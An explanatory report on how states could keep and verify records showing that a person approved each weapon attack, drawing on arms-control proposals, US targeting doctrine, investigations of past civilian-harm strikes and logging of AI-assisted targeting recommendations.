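# Records of human authorisation in targeting: how a state could show that a person approved each attack

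## Human control over weapons and why it is checked through records

An authorisation record is the stored evidence of who approved an attack, under what authority, on what information and when. Such records matter because some weapons can now attack with or without a human decision, while most governments hold that people must stay in control of the use of force. Someone who sees only the strike usually cannot tell whether a person decided on it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information often does not show how far people were involved in a given attack.

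States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, but without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

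### Remotely operated, semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

A remotely operated weapon is an uncrewed weapon that a person controls from a control station, ordering each attack individually. The operator watches video and other sensor data, assesses the scene and decides what to attack, though software may handle take-off, landing and the flight path. The Turkish company STM describes its Kargu-2 strike drone as a weapon of this kind, with a human operator meant to carry out the entire precision strike.

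A semi-autonomous weapon does more of the work itself but engages only targets that a person has selected. Early versions of the Switchblade 600 are an example of a loitering munition, a small aircraft that waits in the air and then dives into its target, that worked this way. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an operator piloted it for most of the flight, and its guidance system could keep pursuing the selected target if the radio link failed.

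Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. It need not use artificial intelligence or be new. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect, attack and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s. Autonomous weapons differ from others because their surroundings trigger the attack, so the user does not know or choose the exact target, time or place. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, treat this as the core problem.

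Two further phrases describe where the person stands in the "loop", the chain of decisions that runs from finding a target to firing at it. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon does not fire until a person acts. Anduril's Altius drone can search for and recognise targets, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each one. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon proceeds unless a person stops it. The American Phalanx, a close-in defence gun with an automatic mode, works like this. The US Department of Defense counts supervised weapons of this type as autonomous because they can engage targets "without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). An operator in the loop gives a command that can be stored, but an operator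 on the loop may do nothing, which leaves the absence of a veto as the only trace of control.

The border between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on what it means for a person to have "selected" a target, and the American definitions are loose on this point. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, asked whether the operator has to move a cursor over the target's image or can just say "go" when the weapon has found only one candidate. The Pentagon's rules also let a person select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is uncertain whether the original approval still covers a hunt for the individual tanks,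 and even a perfect record of that approval would not settle the question.

### What meaningful human control is taken to require

"Meaningful human control" is the usual name for the requirement that a person understands, decides on and answers for a use of force. The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in 2013, and many governments adopted it, partly because it is vague enough for states to use even when they disagree.

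The fullest attempt to give it content among ethicists and lawyers close to the campaign for a ban comes from Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*. They derive three tasks for the human from the main objections to autonomous weapons. The person has to act as a fail-safe, preventing breaches of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. The person's involvement has to make it possible to hold someone accountable. And decisions over life, physical integrity and property have to come from a moral agent, which a machine is not. Adapting a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, they then distinguish five levels of control:

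1. A person selects the targets and initiates every attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can abort.
5. Software selects and attacks on the basis of goals that people set at the planning or activation stage, with no further human part.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would make levels 1 and 2 the default, allow levels 3 and 4 only as internationally agreed exceptions, and rule out level 5. Phalanx would be one of the exceptions because it defends occupied sites or vehicles. An entry recording only that an operator pressed "approve" would look much the same at each of the first three levels. To distinguish these levels, a record has to include what the software proposed and what else the operator could have chosen.

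Other proposals set different requirements for human control. Gubrud and Altmann set a very demanding standard. The commander, who holds the authority for the attack, must be able to distinguish combatants from non-combatants and weigh the likely harm without relying on machine assessment or target recognition, and must hold fire if the information is not good enough to do so. Boulanin and colleagues, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross, take a broader view of control, which includes limits on the type of target, the area and the duration of an attack, measures to keep civilians out of the area, and the operator's ability to supervise and intervene. If much of the control lies in limits that people set before launch, a record of only the last click before firing will leave out much of it.

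Governments differ along similar lines. They agree that people must have a part in the decision but disagree on how large it should be. The US Department of Defense requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and American diplomats explained in 2016 that they had left the phrase open on purpose because the right level depends on the situation. The Geneva drafters settled for a time on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the wording in the expert group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*. When a later version spoke of "control and human judgment", Turkey's delegation said, according to a UN transcript, that the words set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control.

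### Why inspecting the weapon does not settle it

A ban on *all* armed uncrewed vehicles would be fairly easy to verify, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns and hard points under the wings. But Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, considers such a ban no longer achievable, since around 40 countries already have armed uncrewed aircraft and will not give them up soon. The remaining option is to permit remotely operated weapons and forbid autonomous ones.

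An inspector enforcing that rule could not tell from a drone's airframe, sensors or munitions whether it needs a human command to attack, because the hardware would be identical either way. The difference lies in the control software, which either requires a human command or lets the onboard computer give it. Gubrud and Altmann pointed out that a semi-autonomous weapon may already be able to find, track and prioritise targets while it waits for a "go" signal. Converting it to full autonomy "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch".

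Just Security reports that the Altius could plausibly count as autonomous by its technical capacity, but that its design and operating procedures keep a person in the loop. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible autonomous use of the Kargu-2 drone in Libya against logistics convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, but STM, its manufacturer, disputes this. The dispute is about how a force used the drone on particular days, which an examination of the model could not show.

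The inspector might then ask to read the software. Gubrud and Altmann expected armed forces to refuse this as far too intrusive. They cite no actual refusal, but their prediction is hard to doubt, because the code that guides a weapon to its target would also help an enemy divert it. Even with access, an inspector could confirm that a weapon has no autonomous option only by excluding every way the program might produce one, which Gubrud and Altmann thought virtually impossible.

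Even if a state opened its code and inspectors found nothing, technicians could load a modified version soon after the inspectors left. This is the strongest step in the argument because it holds even if the state cooperates fully and the inspection is perfect. Only a permanent check on the software would prevent such a change, and a force that refuses a single inspection is unlikely to accept permanent monitoring. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence likewise called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", as Altmann notes, though it also recommended a search for technical means of verification.

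### Checking past attacks instead

Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking human control through records in a May 2013 working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on autonomous weapons. They argued that even if nobody can establish in advance what a weapon is able to do, it is still possible to establish afterwards whether a person commanded a given attack. They wanted proof that the human had been "in the loop", not "on the loop". Each state would keep a record of every engagement, and would give particular records to a proposed international treaty implementing organisation when there was enough evidence to suspect illegal autonomous operation. A hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, would reveal any tampering while the state kept the contents to itself.

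The legal rule changes along with the method of checking. Altmann proposes a positive duty under which a responsible and accountable human must control each attack, with exceptions for automatic close-in defence. A state that has kept the evidence can show that a certain officer gave a certain command at a certain second, although it can never prove that its arsenal contains no hidden function. The two researchers called their scheme a conceptual sketch, and eleven years later Altmann still listed development, testing and a systematic study of cheating among the remaining tasks.

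After-the-fact verification can show how someone used a weapon, but not what the weapon can do. A drone with an autonomous mode that nobody has ever switched on will produce records that show no violations.

How much this gap matters depends on the purpose of the rule. IHL requires distinction, proportionality and precautions in attacks, and an autonomous mode that stays off breaks none of these rules. But the gap is serious for stability between rival powers. Altmann argues that fear of an opponent's hidden weapons drives even honest states to hide some of their own. He also notes that the time a machine saves matters little against a much weaker enemy but may be decisive against an equal one. A state could therefore fight small wars for years under scrupulous human control, with little temptation to do otherwise, and switch to the autonomous mode at the start of a large one. Clean records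 from the small wars would be weak evidence of how it would fight the large one.

Gubrud and Altmann saw the danger that states would secretly prepare autonomous options, but argued that militarily potent systems need development and testing on a scale that would be difficult to conceal. That may still be true of swarms built to destroy major weapon systems, but it looks weaker for small drones, whose trials need not attract much notice. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with quadcopters that could adjust their flight after losing the pilot's signal and prioritise targets with onboard computer vision, although operators had selected the final target groups. Earlier that year, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia had deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator.

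### Who would read the records

Several groups need proof of human control, and each needs different evidence. A commander wants to know, soon after a strike, whether the operator stayed within the order. A log of times, targets and names from the force's own systems may be enough, since the commander has little reason to suspect that it was forged. Military investigators examining civilian deaths have to reconstruct what the operator saw on the screen and what information was missing from it.

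A criminal court has to connect the act to a person and to that person's state of mind. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that international criminal law requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, so the prosecution needs evidence of what the accused knew as well as proof of approval. Members of a parliament are more likely to ask whether the armed forces keep to their declared policy over hundreds of attacks. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes a Pentagon official as saying in June 2026 that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". It also describes revised targeting doctrine from April that envisaged systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. A legislator testing the official's claim would need figures or a fair sample across all attacks, and one well-documented strike would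 not help much.

An international body needs assurance that the state has not altered or omitted any records, but it does not need most of the tactical detail until it examines a particular attack. An adversary is the hardest reader to satisfy. It will suspect that the other side staged or edited whatever it releases, and it would study genuine footage for military purposes. Altmann rejects live monitoring of the battlefield because an adversary could use the footage this way, and proposes that states hand over the original data only once it is no longer relevant to the fighting, perhaps months after the attack.

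## How attacks are authorised and recorded today

Armed forces already record a good deal when they attack a planned target, mostly so that the next person in the chain can do their job. The American procedure is the best documented in public. It follows Joint Publication 3-60, the US doctrine on joint targeting, whose latest public edition is Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018). NDTV reports updates in September 2024 and April 2026 that are not public, so some details below may have changed.

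### A planned attack, from folder to damage report

Suppose a commander wants to cut the enemy's supply of rockets, and an analyst proposes destroying a warehouse. The doctrine divides the work into six phases. The commander sets objectives, the staff develop targets and then compare weapons, the commander decides and assigns forces, the units plan and carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result.

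Nomination begins with an electronic target folder. The Joint Chiefs of Staff prescribe the folder's structure and supply a sample checklist in a separate instruction on target development. The folder holds the warehouse's location, images of it, an account of what it does for the enemy and references for each claim. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* explains that the force has to show in the folder that a building is, say, an insurgent weapons cache and not a general store full of civilians. Commanders also have to answer set questions, such as how the enemy is likely to react to losing the target.

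Other intelligence agencies then vet the folder by checking whether the evidence supports the analyst's claims. Popular Science names the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency among them. Validation is a separate test of whether the target serves the commander's objectives and whether the force may lawfully attack it. A target that passes goes onto a list in an intelligence database, and staff compare it with the no-strike list of hospitals, schools, places of worship and other protected sites. These steps leave a record of comments, dates and list entries, but a folder that was accurate when the analyst wrote it may be wrong by the time anyone uses it.

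A military lawyer reads the case during validation and usually again before approval, and advises the commander, who makes the decision. The advice may be a written opinion, initials on a form, or an unrecorded remark in a meeting.

Planners then estimate the harm to civilians. The American method has five levels. At the first, planners check little more than whether any civilian object is within reach of the weapon's effects, while at the last they estimate the number of casualties from the type of building and the time of day. When the estimate is higher, a more senior officer makes the decision. The worksheet is probably the most useful document in the chain for showing what the commander was told to expect, but most of it concerns the target's surroundings. If the folder wrongly describes a building as military, the mistake will largely carry over into the estimate.

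The joint force commander, or a deputy with delegated authority, approves targets together in a list. Each part of the force nominates targets, and staff merge and rank the nominations into what the doctrine calls a joint integrated prioritised target list. In a large campaign, the list can hold hundreds of entries. The signed list and the briefing slides show that the warehouse was on the list when the commander approved it, but not how much time, if any, the commander spent considering the warehouse.

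Commanders order air strikes through the air tasking order, a daily document that assigns aircraft, weapons and times. The U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 3-60 Targeting* treats producing and distributing this order as a separate stage. The crew that flies the mission produces cockpit video, radio traffic and a written mission report. The recordings take up a lot of space, so a unit may record over them unless someone asks for a copy in time. A cruise missile has no cockpit video. The sailors who launch it have an order and a set of coordinates, but they do not see the target.

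Analysts then compare images from before and after the strike. They judge the physical damage first, then whether the warehouse still works, then the effect on the enemy's supply as a whole, and they may recommend a second strike. Their reports record effects on the target, and satellite images do not show civilians under a collapsed roof, so a report that mentions no civilian deaths is weak evidence that there were none.

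No single file brings all this together, so an investigator who wants to know who approved the strike on the warehouse has to combine a folder in an intelligence database, a list from a headquarters, a tasking order and whatever the firing unit kept. Ground forces add more records because they run a separate cycle with its own list of high-payoff targets, according to a Joint Chiefs of Staff student guide for the Joint Targeting School.

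Alliances further complicate how attacks are authorised and recorded. NATO's joint targeting doctrine, AJP-3.9, defines "target" to cover any area, structure, object or person against which a force can use lethal or non-lethal means. The United States found this definition too broad and reserved the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition operations. When one country's officer orders an attack and another country's aircraft drops the bomb, the records can therefore be split between the two countries.

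### When the target appears without warning

The warehouse stays in place for weeks, but a rocket launcher on a lorry may stay for only minutes. For such targets, the doctrine has a shorter procedure called dynamic targeting, with the steps find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The American services share a detailed manual on it, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022). Its distribution is restricted and its appendices are kept on a classified network, so outsiders cannot tell what it requires units to record.

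If the launcher was never on a list, it has no folder and nobody has vetted it, and the only evidence that it is a launcher is what a drone's camera shows at that moment. Staff make a quick estimate of civilian harm instead of the full one. A lawyer may be in the operations centre, reachable by telephone, or asleep. Authority to approve the attack also passes down from the joint force commander to an officer whom the rules call the target engagement authority, and sometimes to the commander of the troops on the ground. Soldiers who are under fire, or believe that they are, can use force in self-defence without asking a superior.

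In close air support, approval and command tend to be given together in a few spoken words. A controller on the ground reads the pilot a standard nine-line brief, which includes the target's description and location, and then clears the aircraft to fire. Unless someone recorded the radio channel, the only later evidence of the exchange is what the two people remember. Drone operations usually leave more evidence, because crews, analysts and headquarters talk in chat rooms where each message is marked with a name and a time.

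Chat logs and cockpit recordings can show what led to a decision to attack, as they did after a strike in the Afghan province of Uruzgan on 21 February 2010. A Predator drone crew in Nevada followed three vehicles for hours while analysts in Florida watched the same video and typed what they saw. The analysts reported possible children. Later messages described them as adolescents, and the ground commander, who relied on the crew's summary, came to believe that the convoy held only armed men. Helicopters then destroyed the vehicles and killed as many as 23 people. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the American investigation, blamed the crew's inaccurate and unprofessional reporting along with failures in the command posts. He could do so because the intermediate messages survived. A record of only the final request and approval would have shown that the commander acted reasonably on what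 he had heard.

### What binds states to keep records

No treaty in force obliges a state to log each human approval of an attack. The treaties regulate how commanders behave, which creates an indirect need for records, because an officer who has to justify a decision needs evidence.

The main rule on precautions is Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if the target proves to be civilian or the harm excessive. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it accepts much of this as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. A commander can comply with the article without keeping a written record of these steps.

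Command responsibility comes closer to a duty to record. Under Articles 86 and 87 of the same protocol, commanders must prevent, suppress and report breaches by their subordinates. Superiors are answerable if they knew of a breach, or had information from which they should have concluded there was one, and did not do what they could to stop or punish it. A good log would show which information reached the commander and when. But the rule gives a commander who expects trouble no particular reason to want a log, because it could also show that the commander ignored a warning.

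States also have a duty to investigate. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which bind practically every state, require states to search for people accused of grave breaches, such as wilful killing of civilians, and bring them to court. Customary law extends this duty to other war crimes. The duty arises only from a suspicion, so a strike that nobody complains about leads to no investigation and creates no duty to assemble evidence. Non-binding guidelines published by the Geneva Academy and the Red Cross in 2019 address this gap by recommending that forces routinely record their operations.

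In Europe, human rights law also applies to attacks, and recordings can help an officer whose decision is investigated. In September 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered two American F-15s to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz in Afghanistan. The bombs killed dozens of people, many of them civilians. German prosecutors closed the case because they accepted that the colonel had believed only insurgents were at the site. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021) the European Court of Human Rights held that their investigation had been adequate. It gave weight to recorded radio traffic and thermal video from the aircraft, which supported the colonel's account independently of his testimony.

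National law can place stricter requirements on a military than treaties do. Congress requires the Pentagon to report every year on civilian casualties from American operations, and a Pentagon directive on the law of war requires commanders to report possible violations up the chain of command. Meeting either requirement depends on keeping records, but neither specifies what the record of an approval must contain.

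Australia has accepted more of the treaty law than the United States. It is a party to the First Additional Protocol, so the articles on precautions and command responsibility bind it as treaty obligations, and its Criminal Code makes commanders liable for war crimes that they should have prevented. Its Archives Act of 1983 forbids officials to destroy government records without permission or another lawful ground. The Act protects a strike log once it exists but does not require anyone to create one. *ADDP 3.14 Targeting*, the Australian Defence Force's doctrine, sets out the targeting procedure in phases much like the American ones and calls the fourth "force apportionment". Doctrine guides officers, and commanders can enforce it through orders, but breaking it is not in itself a breach of international law.

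### What policies add

The US Department of Defense sets out its policy on autonomy in weapons in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives January 2023 as the date of the latest revision. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the secretary of defence had 90 days to issue the update and must review the directive every year from then on. The 90 days ended on 3 September. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending. On this evidence, the 2023 text is still in force.

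The 2023 directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions and give operators controls they can understand. People who authorise or operate the weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive does not require units to log each approval of an attack.

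Part of the reason is how the policy began. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, studied the 2012 version and distinguished direct control, where a person can intervene in what the machine does, from indirect control, where people rely on design, testing and training to make the machine behave as intended. The directive concentrated on indirect control, with the notable exception that a weapon had to stop or ask for further instructions if it could not complete an engagement as the operator intended. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the revision did not radically change the original policy and called it an inadequate response to concerns including accountability.

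The directive also covers weapons, but much of the decision may now happen in software that is not usually regarded as a weapon. CSIS argues that programs which assign targets and decide when to strike without an operator should count as autonomous weapons. As the directive is now read, the Pentagon could test and approve a missile under it while the program that put the target on the list was not covered. This is a strong point about where evidence of control would have to come from, even for readers who do not share CSIS's enthusiasm for fielding such software quickly. Separate rules for governing AI in national security systems may fill part of the gap. The June memorandum orders these rules and rescinds the Biden administration's October 2024 memorandum on the subject, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

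The Pentagon adopted five AI principles in February 2020. Under the "traceable" principle, its personnel should understand how an AI system works and have "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". An auditor could use these records to find out how engineers trained a target-recognition program, but not who used it to approve a particular attack.

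The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It commits them to let their own defence personnel audit the methods, data and documentation behind military AI. The declaration is not legally binding, and it too covers the development of these systems more than individual strikes.

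So neither the published binding rules nor these policies require a log of each human approval. Firlej and Taeihagh point out that rules of engagement are classified and may specify in more detail what operators must do. Some headquarters may well have a standing order requiring an officer to log every approval by name. A state that wanted credit for such an order would have to publish it, or at least let someone check it.

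### What investigators found when they looked

Past investigations are a better guide to the value of existing records, because they show which questions investigators could answer from the records and which depended on witnesses' memories.

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Several of them told investigators that it had been descending towards the ship and gaining speed, as an attacker might. But data tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system showed that the aircraft had climbed steadily, reached about 12,000 feet by the time the ship fired, and transmitted a civilian identification code.

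Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, thought that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part in the crew's mistaken reports. He did not conclude that they had lied. One operator had also reported a military code, probably because his equipment was still pointed at the airfield the airliner had left and picked up another aircraft there. The recorded data were plainly better evidence of what the aircraft did than the testimony was, but they were less help in explaining the decision to fire. Nobody disputed that Captain Will Rogers had ordered the launch, and to learn why, Fogarty had to ask what people in the control room had told Rogers. A record of only the correct sensor data and the captain's order would suggest that he fired on an aircraft he could see was climbing, when he had been told it was descending.

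On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on the Médecins Sans Frontières trauma hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour. The charity counted 42 dead. US Central Command published a heavily redacted investigation in April 2016, which found that the crew and the ground commander had meant to attack a Taliban-held building a few hundred metres away. It described a chain of human errors made worse by procedural and equipment failures. Sixteen people received administrative punishments, and none faced criminal charges.

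Communication failed repeatedly that night. The aircraft had taken off early, without the usual briefing and without loading the no-strike list. Its data link failed on the way, so it could not send video to headquarters or exchange electronic messages. Because the aircraft had moved away to avoid a possible missile, the coordinates of the intended building directed its sensors to an open field, and the crew picked the nearest large building that fitted a spoken description. The ground commander could see neither building. Recordings made aboard the aircraft, including the crew's conversation, still let investigators trace how the crew came to apply the description of one building to the other.

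About a minute before firing, the crew radioed their headquarters the coordinates of the building they were about to attack, which were the hospital's. The headquarters had a no-strike list that included the hospital, but nobody checked the coordinates against it. The charity telephoned an American officer about 12 minutes into the attack, and the command took about another 17 minutes to understand what was happening. A named commander had authorised a strike that night, but on a different building. A log that recorded his approval without the approved location would have been accurate, but it would have omitted the central fact of the case, that the crew attacked a building he had not authorised them to attack.

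On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a family's courtyard in Kabul. The officers in charge believed that the driver was preparing a bomb attack on the airport. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The Pentagon at first defended the attack, but admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after a *New York Times* investigation cast serious doubt on the official account.

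Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the case and interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. He reported in November that he had found no violation of the law of war. He blamed execution errors, combined with confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what one already believes) and communication breakdowns. The recorded evidence was excellent compared with that in the earlier cases. Drones had followed the car for about eight hours, and the video showed a child roughly two minutes before the launch, though Said thought a viewer could easily miss the child.

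Good video therefore did not prevent the mistake or bring out the truth quickly. Documents that the *New York Times* later obtained through a lawsuit showed that military analysts had reported possible civilian casualties within minutes of the strike and had concluded within about three hours that children were dead. The force had this information almost three weeks before the public admission.

**Minab, 28 February 2026.** On the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has not yet published its own report. Its contents are known mainly from officials who spoke anonymously for the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), so the details are less certain than those of the other three cases.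 These officials said that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. In July, President Trump still said that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what had happened.

This was a failure of planned targeting, the heavily documented procedure. The Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, but had since been walled off and operated openly as a school. The intelligence and the images were out of date. The administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, with more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which shortened the time for finalising them. The Pentagon had cut the staff who work on civilian protection, and they never reviewed the site. Some personnel at Central Command also expected Palantir's Maven Smart System, the targeting software they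 used, to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir answered that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its defects, and has since built tools for re-checking the intelligence behind a target.

The officials described small decisions and missed chances that added up, none of them catastrophic on its own. This is a problem for an approval record, because if each officer passed on a folder that looked complete, every signature in the file may be genuine, and the fault lies in checks that nobody carried out and so nobody recorded. The date of the newest image in the folder would probably have revealed more than the name of the commander who approved the list.

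The one public official finding on Minab comes from a UN fact-finding mission. In September 2026 the mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding covered the strike on the school and a second strike the same day at Lamerd, where tungsten pellets killed 22 people at a sports complex and in a residential area. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the mission's 18-page report is not binding.

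Advisers to the defence secretary have told staff that the Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike will not appear before the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials say that the work has been all but complete for months, but the Pentagon calls the investigation ongoing. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of its completion. The Pentagon decides when a report is complete, so it could postpone that deadline by continuing to call the investigation ongoing. The Senate's draft also seeks to force the release of this and other investigations of civilian harm, and negotiators have yet to agree on a text.

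### Ukraine's archive of filmed strikes

These investigations all reconstructed events after a disaster. Ukraine collects evidence of ordinary strikes as they happen, on a very large scale, and uses it to reward drone units. Under a scheme often called "e-points", units upload video of their strikes, officials check the footage, and the units earn points to spend on drones and other equipment in an online market. In spring 2025 a destroyed tank was worth 40 points. The government changes the values to steer units towards the targets it considers most urgent.

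The footage goes through Delta, the battlefield management software. According to CSIS, Delta began in 2016 as a digital map drawn by volunteers and now includes live video with AI analysis. CSIS also reports that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month and that drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. Few armed forces have probably ever had so much reviewed video of their own attacks. The scheme also answers the objection that front-line units are too busy to document what they do, since they will document a great deal if they get drones in return.

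The video proves that something of a certain kind exploded at a certain place. Officials need little more than this to prevent two units from claiming the same tank. CSIS describes a typical mission as the work of three to six people, including a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. The commander need not appear in the video, and a drone that had chosen its own target could produce the same footage.

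The reward also skews the archive, because units gain from submitting their successes but have no reason to submit a miss, an aborted attack or a strike that hit a civilian car. A complete set of authorisation records would have to include all of these. Much of the missing information could probably be added with little extra work, since Delta already tracks where each unit's drones are, and an entry could name the commander and give the time of the decision. But the officials who award the points check only whether the target was destroyed, and until they require more, a unit gains nothing by recording who gave the order.

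## What a record of one targeting decision contains

Unlike Ukraine's strike videos, the record that Gubrud and Altmann outlined in 2013 starts with the people at the control station and adds a smaller record from the weapon. Altmann kept the same parts in 2024 and said more specifically where the state would store them. Neither proposal covers the output of software that recommends targets, or the limits of a commander's authority. Entries on both are additions to these proposals, and the failures at Kunduz and Minab give a good idea of what they should contain.

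### The parts in the 2013 and 2024 proposals

The largest part of the record is the video and other data that the station showed the operator. The recorder should capture the operator's screen as well as the drone's camera feed, because a frozen picture or a misplaced label would appear only on the screen.

Another camera films the operator's hands on the controls and the console as the operator sees it. The video connects the electronic command to a physical act. If software issued the command by itself, the video would show that nobody touched the controls at that moment.

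The 2013 paper includes the commands as the console received them, and Altmann adds the commands that the console issued. Comparing the two can reveal a fault between the operator's button and the message to the weapon. The record also holds identity codes for the operator and the commander, and the time of the command to attack.

Gubrud and Altmann would treat the data from just before the operator selects the target up to the command to attack as the primary record. Altmann extends this period until shortly after the command. Neither proposal gives a length in minutes, which matters because in Uruzgan and Kabul the wrong belief had formed long before anyone chose a weapon. A short record would show a calm, orderly attack on people whom everyone already took for fighters. A duty to keep the earlier footage too would be useful.

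The weapon keeps its own record. A device on board detects each missile launch or gun firing, either with its own sensor or through a signal from the weapon, and stores the time and data from the weapon's systems. The independent sensor provides better evidence because the signal comes from the weapon's software, which an investigator may suspect of having acted alone. Immediately after the attack, the console sends its use-of-force identifier to the weapon. If investigators later find the identifier there, the console and weapon were in contact at that time.

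Gubrud and Altmann also suggest rules for the controls. Where several targets are possible, the operator would have to select one with an unmistakable action and then take another action to attack it. The system might also prompt the operator to confirm, an exchange they call "handshaking". The record would then hold separate entries for selection and attack, and an accidental touch would be much less likely to produce both.

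Altmann argues that recording is a small technical step because forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks. Existing data formats partly support him. *UAS Weaponization Technology Pathfinder Program* (2012) describes how an American Shadow drone released a guided munition in response to standardised NATO weapon-control messages. A computer can store such messages as easily as it sends them. ST 0601, a standard for the data that accompanies drone video, has a field for the release of a weapon. West Ridge Systems' *WeaponFired* explains that a reader combines this field with the packet's time stamp to find the moment of release. West Ridge Systems also lists fields in the standard for control commands, their verification and the target's location.

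These fields are of limited help. According to ImpleoTV's *Mandatory Fields*, the only fields required in every packet are a time stamp, a version number and a checksum, which detects transmission errors. A drone's data can therefore pass the test without including anything about weapons. Haivision's *UAS KLV Metadata Tag Filtering* explains that operators of video equipment can also remove chosen fields before transmission. The received copy may then lack something that the aircraft recorded, which is a practical reason to record at both ends. The fields for commands and weapons do not name the person who approved the attack, so recording that name would need new software and new working practices.

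### What AI-assisted targeting adds

Video of the screen would capture any recommendation the software displayed, but a reviewer would have to watch the footage to find it. The footage might not show which version of the program was running, or which possible targets the program had left off the screen. These gaps justify adding four separate entries to the proposals: the recommendation, its stated confidence, the software version and the operator's changes.

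The recommendation should include the evidence behind it. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for Brazil's armed forces, describes a system that would show the operator a threat estimate together with the radar detections, intercepted signals and intelligence reports that support it. After Minab, the entry should also include the date of each source. A reviewer could then see that a recommendation made in February rested on an image several years old.

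If an entry includes a confidence figure, it should state what the figure refers to and the threshold above which the program displays a target, so that the figure can be interpreted later. If a program labels a vehicle "rocket launcher, 0.91", the figure means that 91 out of 100 such vehicles are launchers only if someone has tested the program under similar conditions and found this to be so. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), a proposal for controlling software agents, likewise distinguishes a model's probability from confidence in the operation, which also depends on the quality and age of the data. Even a correct 0.91 would concern only the type of vehicle, not whether civilians were standing beside it.

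Investigators can reproduce a recommendation only if they have the exact software that made it. A version number is enough if the program stays fixed after installation and the force keeps a copy of it and its settings. But a program that keeps learning in use may change from one day to the next under the same number, so the number is not enough. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering the state of each system's model so that a later check detects any change. Under this proposal, a system could lose its permission to operate after an unauthorised learning update.

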